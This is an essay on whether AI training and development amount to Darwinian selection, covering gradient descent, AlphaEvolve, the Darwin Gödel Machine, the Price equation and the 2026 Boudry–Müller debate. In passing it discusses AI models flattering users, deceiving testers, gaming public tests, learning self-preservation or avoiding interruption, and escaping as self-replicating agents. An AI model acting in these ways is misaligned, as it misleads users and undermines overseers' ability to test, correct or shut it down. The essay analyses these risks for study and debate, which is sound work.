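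The basic method of training is gradient descent. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, give the rule for each weight α:

new α = old α − γ × dC/dα.

C is the cost, a measure of the model's error. The derivative dC/dα is the rate at which the cost rises as the weight rises, and γ is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, the derivative is 2 and γ is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The computer does this for all the weights at once, overwrites the old values and repeats, so two sets of weights never compete.

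Reinforcement learning adds variants, because the model commonly writes several answers to the same question before a gradient step favours the high-scoring ones. If flattering answers rise from 50% to 60% of what the model writes, the population of answers has changed variationally, though the weights have still changed transformationally. The same step may also alter answers to questions that never came up in training, where no answers competed.

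Developers can also choose between complete models. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and a company can test checkpoints from one run, or from several runs with different settings, and release the best. OpenAI's A/B test before the April 2025 GPT-4o update was a choice between two versions. Some methods repeat the choice many times. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes one in which a copy of a strong run replaces a weak one and continues training. In another, the next generation inherits only the starting settings of the successful networks, not what they learned.

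In explicit evolutionary search, a program keeps a collection of candidates, makes altered copies of some, scores the copies and uses the better ones as parents.

| Process | Variants | Copied | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | None | Nothing | The old value of each weight |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers to the same question | No text, but answers like the high-scoring ones become more common | The answers themselves |
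| Choice among checkpoints or runs | Complete sets of weights | The winning set | The other sets |
| Evolutionary search | Programs, or the code of agents | The parents' code, with changes | Candidates that fail or score too low |

A company that picks a checkpoint once is like the school that tests children for admission. If the company starts its next set of runs from the winner, gains can build up from round to round, as Lewontin's variational evolution requires.

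### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms. The user supplies a first program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt and asks Google's Gemini models to improve them. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that only correct programs with top scores are added to the database, where they can become parents of new programs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) adds that the database ranks its programs and deletes some when it is full.

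*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this loop as one that "mimics natural selection", and it meets all of Lewontin's conditions: the programs vary, children resemble their parents, and high-scoring programs leave more descendants. Gemini's weights stay fixed throughout the search.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. It also sped up a matrix calculation that Gemini relies on by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system had become a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips.

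The matrix calculation went through both of Lewontin's kinds of change. The change inside AlphaEvolve was variational, because better programs displaced worse ones. Google then put the best program into Gemini's existing training system. That change was transformational, because the system became faster without displacing a rival. The selection was for speed, so it gives no reason to expect Gemini to become more flattering or to change in any other way that users would notice.

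### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs for other purposes, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves the agents that do the improving. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

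The population consists of coding agents. Each is a language model with fixed weights, surrounded by code that gives it tools and instructions. The search starts with one simple agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chance of being the parent and existing children lower it, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent analyses the records of its own tests and proposes a new feature.
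3. It writes the feature into a copy of its code, which becomes the child.
4. The child takes a short coding test, and a longer one if it does well. It enters the archive only if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had acquired more precise editing tools. They had also begun to make several attempts at a task and have another model pick the best, so the search had produced agents that do some sorting themselves.

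Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, which always modified its latest working agent. This is close to a direct comparison of Lewontin's two kinds of change, because a single agent that keeps rewriting itself changes only transformationally. It did worse than the full system on both tests, since one bad rewrite put every later version at a disadvantage. (A version in which the first agent made all the changes also did worse. It improved early and then levelled off.)

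The comparison shows that the archive helped, but not how much of the gain came from sorting. Every new tool first appeared as a difference between a parent and its child, and sorting affected only which children later agents built on. The archive also helped by keeping lower-scoring agents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only the current best agent would have dropped them.

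### The searches of 2026

Later systems have changed how agents become parents and how they inherit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors, scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants does. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lets an agent that has failed a task study how an agent from another lineage handled it. The failing agent works out what the other did differently and writes its own version, rather than having the two programs spliced together. The search raised the Polyglot score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. The selected code scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so much of the improvement must lie in the code.

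An evolutionary search may still involve little cumulative selection. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 runs of AlphaEvolve-style systems, each with 100 rounds. The best program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one, and most of the search went into branches that contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines of code added were ones the same lineage had already deleted.

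The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numerical settings. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the whole run. The adjustment was a search through 24 trials, so it involved some sorting, but it needed no lineage of programs. When they repeated the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs, they almost never got the same program, but the new ones typically reached about three-quarters of the original score. Many of these breakthroughs therefore owed more to the model and its prompt than to the survival of one rare variant.

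### Splitting an update a second time

The Price equation can show sorting inside a company as well as in the market. Its second term, Σ q′(Δz), contains the change in each product, Δz. If a product's new version came from a population of candidates, Δz is also a change in an average, and we can split it in the same way. Let r be a candidate's share of that population and x its trait value:

Δz = Σ (Δr)x + Σ r′(Δx).

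Frank shows that this can continue through any number of levels, such as groups, subgroups and individuals.

Suppose A's maker starts with three copies of the old assistant, each with a sycophancy rate of 0.20. It trains them on different data, and their rates become 0.12, 0.18 and 0.24. The average is now 0.18, so training has contributed −0.02. The maker then keeps the first copy and drops the other two. This sorting lowers the average to 0.12, a contribution of −0.06. A last round of training brings the remaining copy down to 0.10, which contributes another −0.02. The total change is −0.10, the same fall in A's rate as before.

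Suppose also that C's maker rewrote its system prompt without trying alternatives. Weighting each company's changes by its final market share gives a fuller account of the year.

| Source of the change | Contribution to the market average |
|---|---|
| Users moving from A to B | −0.010 |
| A's maker choosing among candidates | −0.024 |
| Training of A's candidates | −0.016 |
| C's new system prompt | −0.020 |
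| Total | −0.070 |

Sorting among products still accounts for one seventh of the improvement, but including the sorting inside the company raises the share to almost half. The update to A was transformational at the market level and partly variational inside the company.

The sum of the two sorting figures does not measure the strength of selection by users, because only the first figure reflects where users went. The second reflects which candidate did best on the maker's tests, and it could stay the same even if users stopped caring about sycophancy.

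The result also depends on when the copies are measured. All three original copies had a sycophancy rate of 0.20, so if we compare only them with the final A, the sorting term is zero and the whole −0.10 looks like change within a lineage. The sorting appears only if someone measures the candidates after training has made them different and before the company discards any. A company would normally have those results, but outsiders usually see only the version it releases.

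### Is gradient descent itself selection?

When a company trains one model and releases it, no candidates compete, so the nested equation finds no sorting. Frank's work suggests a reason to count this as selection anyway. He derives from the Price equation a general law of learning,

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ is the trait or weight, f is the slope of performance, M rescales that slope, b stands for other systematic pushes, and ξ is random noise. Natural selection fits the law because, as Price showed, its sorting term is a slope multiplied by the population's variance, so M is that variance. Gradient descent fits it because each step is a slope multiplied by the step size. As a population's members cluster more and more tightly around their average, the slope across the population approaches the gradient at a single point. Frank concludes that the population and the single set of weights follow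 the same law.

The arithmetic does work. Suppose half of a population of tiny models have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 3, so that the average is 2 and the variance is 1. Let fitness rise by 0.2 for each unit of weight, giving the two kinds fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2. Their shares become 0.4 and 0.6, and the average weight rises to 2.2. Now take a single model with a weight of 2, a performance slope of 0.2 and a step size of 1. One step of gradient descent also takes it to 2.2. (Performance should rise here, so the step goes up the slope instead of down.)

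But the two cases differ in the way Lewontin's distinction is meant to capture, like the two herds of giraffes with the same average neck length. In the population, no model has a weight of 2.2, and none of the models has changed. The single model has changed, but nothing has become more or less common.

However long selection continues, the population's average can't pass 3 unless a new variant appears, but the single model can move past it on its own. Frank notes that a population can't move in a favourable direction if it has no variation in that direction, while someone designing an algorithm is free to choose M. So the two processes can follow the same law and still produce different traits.

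Some methods fall between variational and transformational change. In an evolution strategy, the computer draws several trial sets of weights near the current ones, scores them, and moves the current weights towards the better trials. Real variants compete, but none survives unchanged, because the new weights are a blend. Frank also calls stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of training, a "quasi-population method", because each step averages the gradients from a sample of training examples. However, the variation there is among the examples, since there is only one set of weights.

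A second unification has the same limit. In training, the backpropagation algorithm uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, argues that natural selection does something similar when reproductive success changes the frequency of genes. But he shows that the same rule underlies a standard way of splitting the gap in average income between two groups of workers, which doesn't imply that the gap evolved by selection.

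Selection might act on a population inside the network. Erden and Faltings liken the error reduced by training to a simple fitness landscape. They also mention theories in which groups of neurons in the brain compete and the successful ones take over. A similar theory of artificial networks would require identifying parts that differ from one another and persist while their shares of the population change. This is hard with gradient descent because each step can alter all the parts.

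It seems best, then, not to count gradient descent on one set of weights as selection. If all learning from feedback counted, a single chatbot that its owner retrained every night would be evolving by selection, and so would a child correcting her spelling. "AI evolves by selection" would be true of every trained model by definition, so it could not support forecasts about which traits will spread. Even Lewontin's conditions are only a bare minimum, as Boudry and Friederich point out, and the processes that meet them vary widely. If we also require at least two variants whose shares change, checkpoint choice and evolutionary search still count, as does reinforcement learning at the level of answers, but C's new system prompt and the single retrained model do not.

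### What does the selection act on?

Even if training is a form of selection, we still need to know which traits it favours. The engineer Eric Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, argues that people expect AI systems to want to survive because they picture them as animals. All of an animal's ancestors lived long enough to reproduce, so all its abilities developed in the service of survival and reproduction. In machine learning, he writes, selection acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". Developers keep the weights that reduce error, the designs that learn efficiently and the procedures that reliably produce useful models, and none of these criteria rewards a system for continuing to exist.

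Drexler uses "selection" loosely here, since he includes the adjustment of weights by gradient descent. He also says that gradient descent differs fundamentally from variation and selection, because failed states still provide information about which direction to move, while failed organisms contribute nothing. That contrast doesn't hold for all selection in AI, since in the Mendel Gödel Machine an agent's failures are the main evidence for how to improve it. But his main point doesn't depend on the contrast. A weight changes because the change reduces training error, whether or not it would help a finished system stay in use.

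Drexler accepts that AI may learn to protect itself. A language model can learn self-preservation by imitating the people who wrote its training text, most of whom want to go on living. Reinforcement learning can also produce it, since an agent rewarded only for finishing a long task may score higher when it avoids interruption. Drexler calls such behaviour contingent because it depends on particular choices of data, reward and design, which developers can change. He thinks that AI, like domestic animals, is mostly under pressure to please people, and that this could be catastrophic in its own way.

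In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further and argues that language models only appear to deceive. In biology, successful deception helps the deceiver's genes to spread. Boudry says that a language model has no such stake once a company has deployed it, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

This is most convincing for a model that came from one training run. When a company chooses among checkpoints, it does select whole models, and it may choose one that misleads the testers about its faults. Pelleriti and colleagues studied programs that give a harmless example of the same problem. On competitive programming tasks, two of the four search systems produced programs that did better on the public tests but worse on hidden ones for at least 30% of the problems they tried. This happened without any intent to deceive, because selection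 favoured whatever raised the visible score.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a clearer exception to Drexler's description, because an agent that loses the ability to edit code leaves no descendants, however good it is in other ways. Traits that nobody tests can also spread with successful agents. On SWE-bench, one agent had many descendants, which would have inherited any other peculiarities in its code unless a later edit removed them. Zhang and colleagues warn that this process could amplify misaligned behaviour if the tests leave out safety, although they found no harmful behaviour in their agents.

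Even there, resisting shutdown would not help an agent reproduce. The archive keeps the agent's code whether or not any copy is running, and the agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its test scores and how many children it already has. This kind of selection would favour self-preservation only if the tests rewarded it, or if agents could interfere with the archive or the scoring.

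## Does it matter that engineers design the variation?

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine studies the records of its failed tests before it changes its own code, whereas a bacterium's mutations arise whether or not they would help it. Most changes to AI systems are more like the agent's, because somebody makes them expecting them to work. This looks like a serious problem for Darwinian explanations of AI.

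The question of whether anyone foresees what a new variant will do is easy to confuse with the question of whether anyone chooses which variants last. All four combinations of yes and no answers occur.

| | Nobody chooses which variants last | People choose which variants last |
|---|---|---|
| Blind variation | Bacteria mutate at random, and an antibiotic kills all but the resistant ones. | Plant breeders irradiate seeds to cause random mutations, then breed from the best plants. |
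| Foresighted design | A hacker writes several computer viruses, and the ones that antivirus software misses spread. | Engineers design several aircraft wings, and their company builds the one that tests best. |

As Boudry and Friederich point out, Lewontin's conditions don't specify whether variation is produced with foresight or whether selection is deliberate. Variation, heredity and differences in fitness can be present in all four combinations, so all four can lead to evolution by natural selection in his minimal sense. Foresight still affects how much of a change comes from sorting, because a designer who gets everything right at the first attempt leaves nothing to sort. Deliberate choice affects which traits the sorting favours. A plant breeder, for example, may select for a trait that would kill the plant in the wild.

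### Campbell's blind variation

The American psychologist Donald Campbell thought that even the cleverest designers start by guessing. In a 1960 paper on creative thought, he proposed that people solve new problems by "blind variation and selective retention", meaning that they make guesses without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. The philosopher Karl Popper had already described science as a series of conjectures and refutations. Campbell applied the idea to all processes that produce knowledge, which, according to the Principia Cybernetica Web, range from genetic mutation to scientific model-building.

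Variation can be "blind" without being random. The historian of engineering Walter Vincenti used Campbell's word for exploratory work that lacks adequate guidance but is not random, as McCarty (2003) explains in *the blind man's knowing*. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a short statement of Campbell's position, adds that even a deterministic process can be blind if it is so complex that nobody can tell where it will end without following every step. Training a large AI model is often like this, because the computer follows exact instructions but its operators may have to finish the run to learn how the model behaves.

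Engineers know a lot about what will work, so one might object that their variations aren't blind. Campbell replied that this knowledge came from earlier trial and error, and that their variations are blind wherever they go beyond it. *The Principle of Blind Variation* defends this with Ockham's razor. If foresight didn't come from earlier trials, we would need some further explanation of it, such as a divine designer.

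Campbell thought that perception could also replace riskier trials. An animal that sees a cliff doesn't need to find the edge by walking over it. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell mention models that treat vision, echolocation, sonar and radar together as forms of variation and selection.

Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, is sympathetic to Campbell's claim but worries that it may be true by definition. If new knowledge is whatever goes beyond existing knowledge, then nobody can have it in advance. To test whether the claim could be false, Cziko looks for good fits that arise without selection. A locksmith can push a blank brass key into a lock and use the marks it leaves to file the key into shape, without trying a thousand keys. Similarly, backpropagation computes which way to change a neural network's weights to improve it. It can get stuck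 at a mediocre solution, though, and one remedy is to start again from random weights, which brings back blind variation. Cziko concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every process that produces a good fit now works by selection, though Campbell may still be right that selection produced those processes.

That concession matters for measuring change in AI. An engineer may have learned her skill from thirty years of other people's failed models and still improve this year's model at the first attempt. The old failures help to explain how she knew what to do, but this year's improvement is transformational because no variant of this year's model became less common as another spread.

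Biologists have a related puzzle about the extent to which variation is blind. *Evolutionary Connectionism* raises the question of whether evolution can shape an organism's development so that later mutations tend to be useful, even in environments its ancestors never met. Past selection that only finds what suited past environments seems to be ordinary evolution. The same limit applies to engineers, whose experience is most useful when the new problem resembles the old ones.

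### Propellers, barbed wire and jet engines

Vincenti, who had been an aeronautical engineer, uses five case studies from aeronautics in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) to argue that engineers produce knowledge of their own as well as applying science. The book ends with a variation-selection model of how technology develops. In one of the cases, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers at Stanford between 1916 and 1926. They varied the propellers' shape systematically because no theory could predict well enough which shape would suit a given aircraft. They knew which dimensions were worth varying but not which values would be best.

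Wind tunnels and calculations let engineers reject a bad design without risking a pilot. As these methods improve, fewer bad designs fly, so more of the sorting happens in the laboratory or on the drawing board and less among aircraft in service.

Hindsight can make designers look more foresighted than they were. In a 1994 article, Vincenti described how the American designer John Northrop kept using fixed wheels with streamlined covers in the early 1930s, while others were trying wheels that folded away. Fixed wheels were simpler and lighter, and they added little drag at the speeds of the time. Folding wheels prevailed as aircraft became faster. Vincenti argued that the designers couldn't have known this would happen, even though it seems obvious now.

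The historian George Basalla put more weight on descent. In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), he argued that every new artefact comes from earlier ones, even when it looks like a sudden invention. Barbed wire, for example, was designed, but it imitated the thorny hedges that American farmers had planted to keep cattle in. Basalla also stressed that separate kinds of artefact can combine, as the engine, the bicycle and the carriage did in the motor car, whereas species rarely merge.

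The economist Brian Arthur thought merging was the main source of new technology. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), he argued that a jet engine could never have come from small changes to a piston engine, no matter how many an engineer tested. Its inventors combined components such as compressors and turbines to exploit a different physical principle. He accepted that variation and selection can improve a technology once it exists.

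But combination doesn't always require foresight. In a 2006 computer experiment by Arthur and Wolfgang Polak, a program started with one simple logic circuit and joined circuits at random. It kept any combination that met one of the needs on a list, and could use it as a part in later combinations. Eventually it produced a circuit that adds eight-bit numbers. The complicated circuits didn't appear if the list left out the simpler needs whose solutions would have supplied the parts.

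These writers all accept that people choose among artefacts, but they disagree, mainly about where new artefacts come from. AI provides examples for each view. AlphaEvolve was invented by combining a language model with a database and an automatic evaluator, but the programs inside it evolve by variation and selection.

### Where foresight appears in the Price equation

The Price equation can show how much foresight contributes if somebody measures the variants a company discards. Suppose an assistant has a sycophancy rate of 0.20. Its maker produces three candidates for the next version and keeps the best, which has a rate of 0.10.

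| How the maker produces the candidates | Candidates' rates | Within-lineage change | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind changes | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Some foresight | 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Accurate foresight | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

An outsider would see the same update in all three cases, but the source of the improvement differs. When changes are blind, the average candidate is no better than the old assistant, so all the improvement comes from choosing the best one. With accurate foresight, the candidates are all good, and equally good, before the maker chooses. The sorting term is then zero because it depends on the variance among candidates.

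I made the blind changes average out to zero to keep the numbers simple. In a product that already works well, most blind changes make things worse. If the three rates were 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, the blind changes would raise the average by 0.10 and sorting would then lower it by 0.20, which is twice the total improvement.

Campbell could object that the engineer with accurate foresight also did some sorting, because she considered a dozen ideas and rejected eleven. He may be right, but the equation can't separate that sorting from the rest of the within-lineage term, because nobody built the eleven rejected assistants, so their sycophancy rates are unknown.

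Designers also don't foresee every change within a lineage. They may know how an update will affect one trait but not how it will affect another. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users, and OpenAI did not foresee this effect.

Foresight also affects how much sorting there can be among finished products. It leaves users less to choose between when all makers share it, but can give them more when only one maker has it. If every maker knows how to reach a rate of 0.10, the average stays the same when users switch assistants. If only one maker knows how and its rivals stay at 0.30, the average falls by 0.02 for each tenth of the market that moves to that maker.

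### What can AI developers predict?

Developers can predict some results of training very well. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts how a model's performance will improve with more data, weights or computing power. OpenAI used runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast how well the finished model, released in 2023, would predict text.

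In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues extended this kind of forecast to reinforcement learning, which had been harder to predict. They accurately forecast the performance of a run that took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one training chip working for an hour). To find a training recipe this predictable, they compared many design choices, and the whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. This fits Campbell's account, because the forecast's accuracy depended on earlier trials.

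Forecasts of particular abilities are less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the pattern. A company may therefore know almost exactly how well its next model will predict text, but still have to train it to find out whether it is good at arithmetic or tends to flatter users.

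Automated searches differ just as much in how well informed their changes are. The Brighter Side of News describes AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning. Its changes were nearly blind. The language models in AlphaEvolve-style searches propose better-informed changes, and experiments by Pelleriti and colleagues in 2026 suggest that many of these proposals are good before any sorting.

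### Darwinian spaces

Designing variants with foresight doesn't determine which ones spread. Engineers can design ten harmless assistants and ten manipulative ones with equal skill, and the outcome depends on which ones are selected. Boudry and Friederich therefore think that intelligent guidance of selection matters more than intelligent guidance of variation, though AI involves both.

They start from Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. Each axis measures some feature of an evolving population, such as how accurately its members copy themselves, or how far their success depends on their own traits rather than on accidents. Some populations are in the region where Darwin's theory applies best, while others meet Lewontin's conditions only marginally. For example, empires can grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses copy themselves without producing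 any variation.

Boudry and Friederich expect AI to be a marginal case of natural selection, partly because it isn't clear whether new variants will come from copying errors, as they do in DNA, or from designers. New systems may also be large leaps rather than small modifications. Companies borrow from their competitors too, which mixes the lineages, and Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" as a result.

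Borrowing reduces sorting among products. If three companies copy a rival's improvement, all their assistants get better without the rival gaining any users. But I don't think borrowing between lineages is enough to make AI un-Darwinian. Bacteria constantly borrow genes from other lineages, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and they still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Selection may act on the borrowed gene or piece of software even when the borrowers' family tree is hard to draw.

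They care most about the axis from blind to deliberate selection, and they use domestication as their model for the deliberate end. They define a domesticated population as one whose reproduction people control. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. They argue that AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

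People can reverse the usual effects of natural selection by controlling reproduction. Owners often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. Dog breeding still satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions. But domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army that kept only its deadliest AI weapons would have a domesticated population too.

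Biologists still disagree about what "domesticated" means. Spengler and Oliveira (2026) largely agree with a criticism that one proposed definition "effectively eliminates the distinction" between domesticated species and synanthropic ones (species that live alongside people, such as pigeons). Under a definition that broad, a species can count as domesticated even if nobody controls its breeding. An AI product might likewise become well suited to its users' habits without anyone deciding that it should. Boudry and Friederich's argument can still hold, provided it is understood to depend on control rather than on the word "domesticated".

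### Does Hendrycks change the meaning of "natural selection"?

Boudry and Friederich use domestication to argue that Hendrycks equivocates on "natural selection." Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI because AI meets Lewontin's conditions, and that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. They think the first claim is true in a minimal sense that also covers the breeding of poodles. But they argue that the evidence for the second comes from the wild, where nobody controls who reproduces, so the two claims together don't imply that AI will become selfish.

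Hendrycks could answer that he uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for anything that spreads its own information at others' expense. Boudry and Friederich think we would have little to fear from AI that was selfish only in this sense. We could say that a cocker spaniel's genes are selfish because they manipulate people into copying them by giving the dog floppy ears, but it is simpler to say that people like floppy ears. Hendrycks needs to show that AI will be selfish in a way that harms people, and the minimal conditions don't guarantee that.

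An intelligent AI might also work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI would do this if it understood its situation well enough, but object that the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For a properly Darwinian explanation, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their designers successfully selecting against it.

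They are right that deception can't explain how selfishness first appears, but it could explain why selfishness lasts. Training might accidentally produce a model that protects itself and hides the fact, and testers might then choose it over an equally selfish model that hides its selfishness less well. The testers would be selecting deliberately, but nobody would have intended the result.

In an appendix, Hendrycks defends his use of the term "natural selection". He argues that the people who supposedly control AI often have to do what competition requires. A company that chooses the more profitable of two agents may wish it could afford the safer one. If selecting an AI for competitiveness counts as natural selection, he writes, then "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He adds that deliberate selection can come too late. Once people depend on an agent,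 replacing it could be as hard as shutting down the internet and designing a more secure one from scratch.

He also quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about biology. Darwin began the *Origin of Species* with pigeon fanciers and farmers. But they think the distinction between artificial and natural selection is crucial for forecasting which traits will spread.

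Hendrycks's point about competition seems right to me, since a breeder who has to sell the puppies can't breed whatever she likes. But competition doesn't necessarily favour selfishness, because that depends on what the buyers want. Boudry and Friederich mention that flying became steadily safer while airlines competed. Passengers cared about safety, and regulators insisted on it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly legal settlements that helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

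They admit that AI is harder to regulate. A reactor can fail in a fairly small number of well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI can go wrong in countless ways, and its makers often can't explain how it works. Customers also may not notice the harm. Plane crashes are widely reported, but someone whose chatbot flatters them may enjoy it, and if an agent breaks the law for its owner, the victims are other people. Competition will push breeders towards safety only if buyers value and can recognise it, or if somebody makes the sellers pay for the damage.

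Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a process between planned breeding and natural selection. People who simply keep their favourite animals can change a breed over many generations without meaning to. Chatbot users seem to fit this description better than either extreme. They choose deliberately, but only for themselves, without trying to shape chatbots in general.

### The exchange of 2026

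Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction. Their breeder scenario is roughly Boudry and Friederich's domestication, and their ecosystem scenario is the loss of domestication. But they think the comparison with domestic animals is too comforting. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections. The argument then continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July, and later on Boudry's website.

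They first object that domestication presumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model with open weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that domestication was never centralised. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own decisions, often without thinking about the breed. He adds that when breeders want different things, their animals diverge, so having many selectors makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish.

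This works only if the selectors want different things. Dog owners did, because some wanted hunters and others wanted herders or lapdogs. But if most chatbot users like agreement, their separate choices will all push models toward agreeing with them. A crowd is also worse at ending a dangerous line. A single breeder can refuse to breed from it, but nobody can recall every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

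Müller and colleagues also argue that selection continues after an AI leaves its maker. A company may select for docility, while a social media platform selects for whatever keeps people scrolling and criminals select for skill in attack. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, but says people would still be breeding AIs for human purposes, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. I think he is right that this isn't blind selection, but control of reproduction protects the public only if the people in control care about the public.

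The most important disagreement is about traits that affect control of AI, such as intelligence, which Müller and colleagues fear will help AI escape that control. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance doesn't come automatically with intelligence. Somebody has to program it, or it has to arise from thousands of generations of blind selection.

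Chess computers show that not every kind of intelligence makes a machine unruly. But they are a poor guide to systems that can write software or persuade people, because nothing a chess program learns about chess would help it stay switched on. An unwanted goal can also arise without blind selection and without anybody programming it. Even Drexler, who shares much of Boudry's scepticism, accepts that ordinary training can produce self-preservation. Still, the chess example shows that ability and motive are separate, so Müller and colleagues still need a reason to expect the motive.

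In their July reply, Müller and colleagues warn again of the danger of judging complex AI only by its outward behaviour. Boudry answers that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs for thousands of years by how they looked and behaved, without knowing anything about genes.

That is true, but the history of breeding doesn't entirely support him. He and Friederich mention that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by reactivating dormant genes. The breeders could discard such a potato once they recognised it. Developers may not be able to withdraw an AI in time if it fails rarely but disastrously, after passing all its tests and spreading to millions of users.

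Boudry's best evidence that domestication is working is that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has given companies strong incentives to improve their alignment tools, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. A model could learn to do well on the tests without improving elsewhere. Calling this domestication is also a problem, because a farmer can only choose which bulls will breed, while a company can change the model it already has. Much of what Boudry describes is therefore transformational change, and it gives developers a means of control that no breeder had until genetic engineering.

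Neither side thinks AIs could safely reproduce without supervision. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, although he suspects that some will escape eventually. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He concedes in a footnote that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but thinks escaped AIs would be different because they would face well-behaved AIs as well as people.

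A reader's comment under Boudry's essay compares such an escape to dogs going feral. Feral dogs still wag their tails and tend to lick people rather than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. Escaped AIs would also start with the traits their developers had given them. How long those traits lasted would depend on how fast the AIs varied and how strongly their new surroundings selected against docility.

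The two sides also respond differently to their uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks the principle has a bad record because it ignores what people lose by rejecting a technology. His examples are genetically modified crops and nuclear power, where he blames excessive caution for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. He allows that a truly catastrophic risk might justify an exception.

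They still disagree about how close AI is to going feral. Hendrycks thinks competition between companies already amounts to the dangerous kind of natural selection. Müller and colleagues believe only that open weights and self-copying agents are bringing AI closer to that point. Boudry sees AI as fully domesticated, since people still set the tests and decide what to release. Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds, but judging by house cats, these won't be obvious, since people feed cats and neuter many of them yet still don't control most of their breeding.

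## Does inheriting learned changes disqualify a Darwinian account?

Developers often make a new AI model by training an old one further, so the new model starts with whatever the old one had learned. Biologists call the inheritance of changes acquired during an individual's lifetime Lamarckian. A population can have both Lamarckian and Darwinian evolution, as Darwin himself believed, although people often treat the two as rivals. Inheriting learned changes therefore doesn't by itself put AI development outside Darwin's theory. It is harder to decide how much of a change can come from learning and imitation before "selection" stops being a useful name for it. Scholars of human culture have argued about this for decades, because people also learn things and pass them on.

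### Ducks, beetles and giraffes

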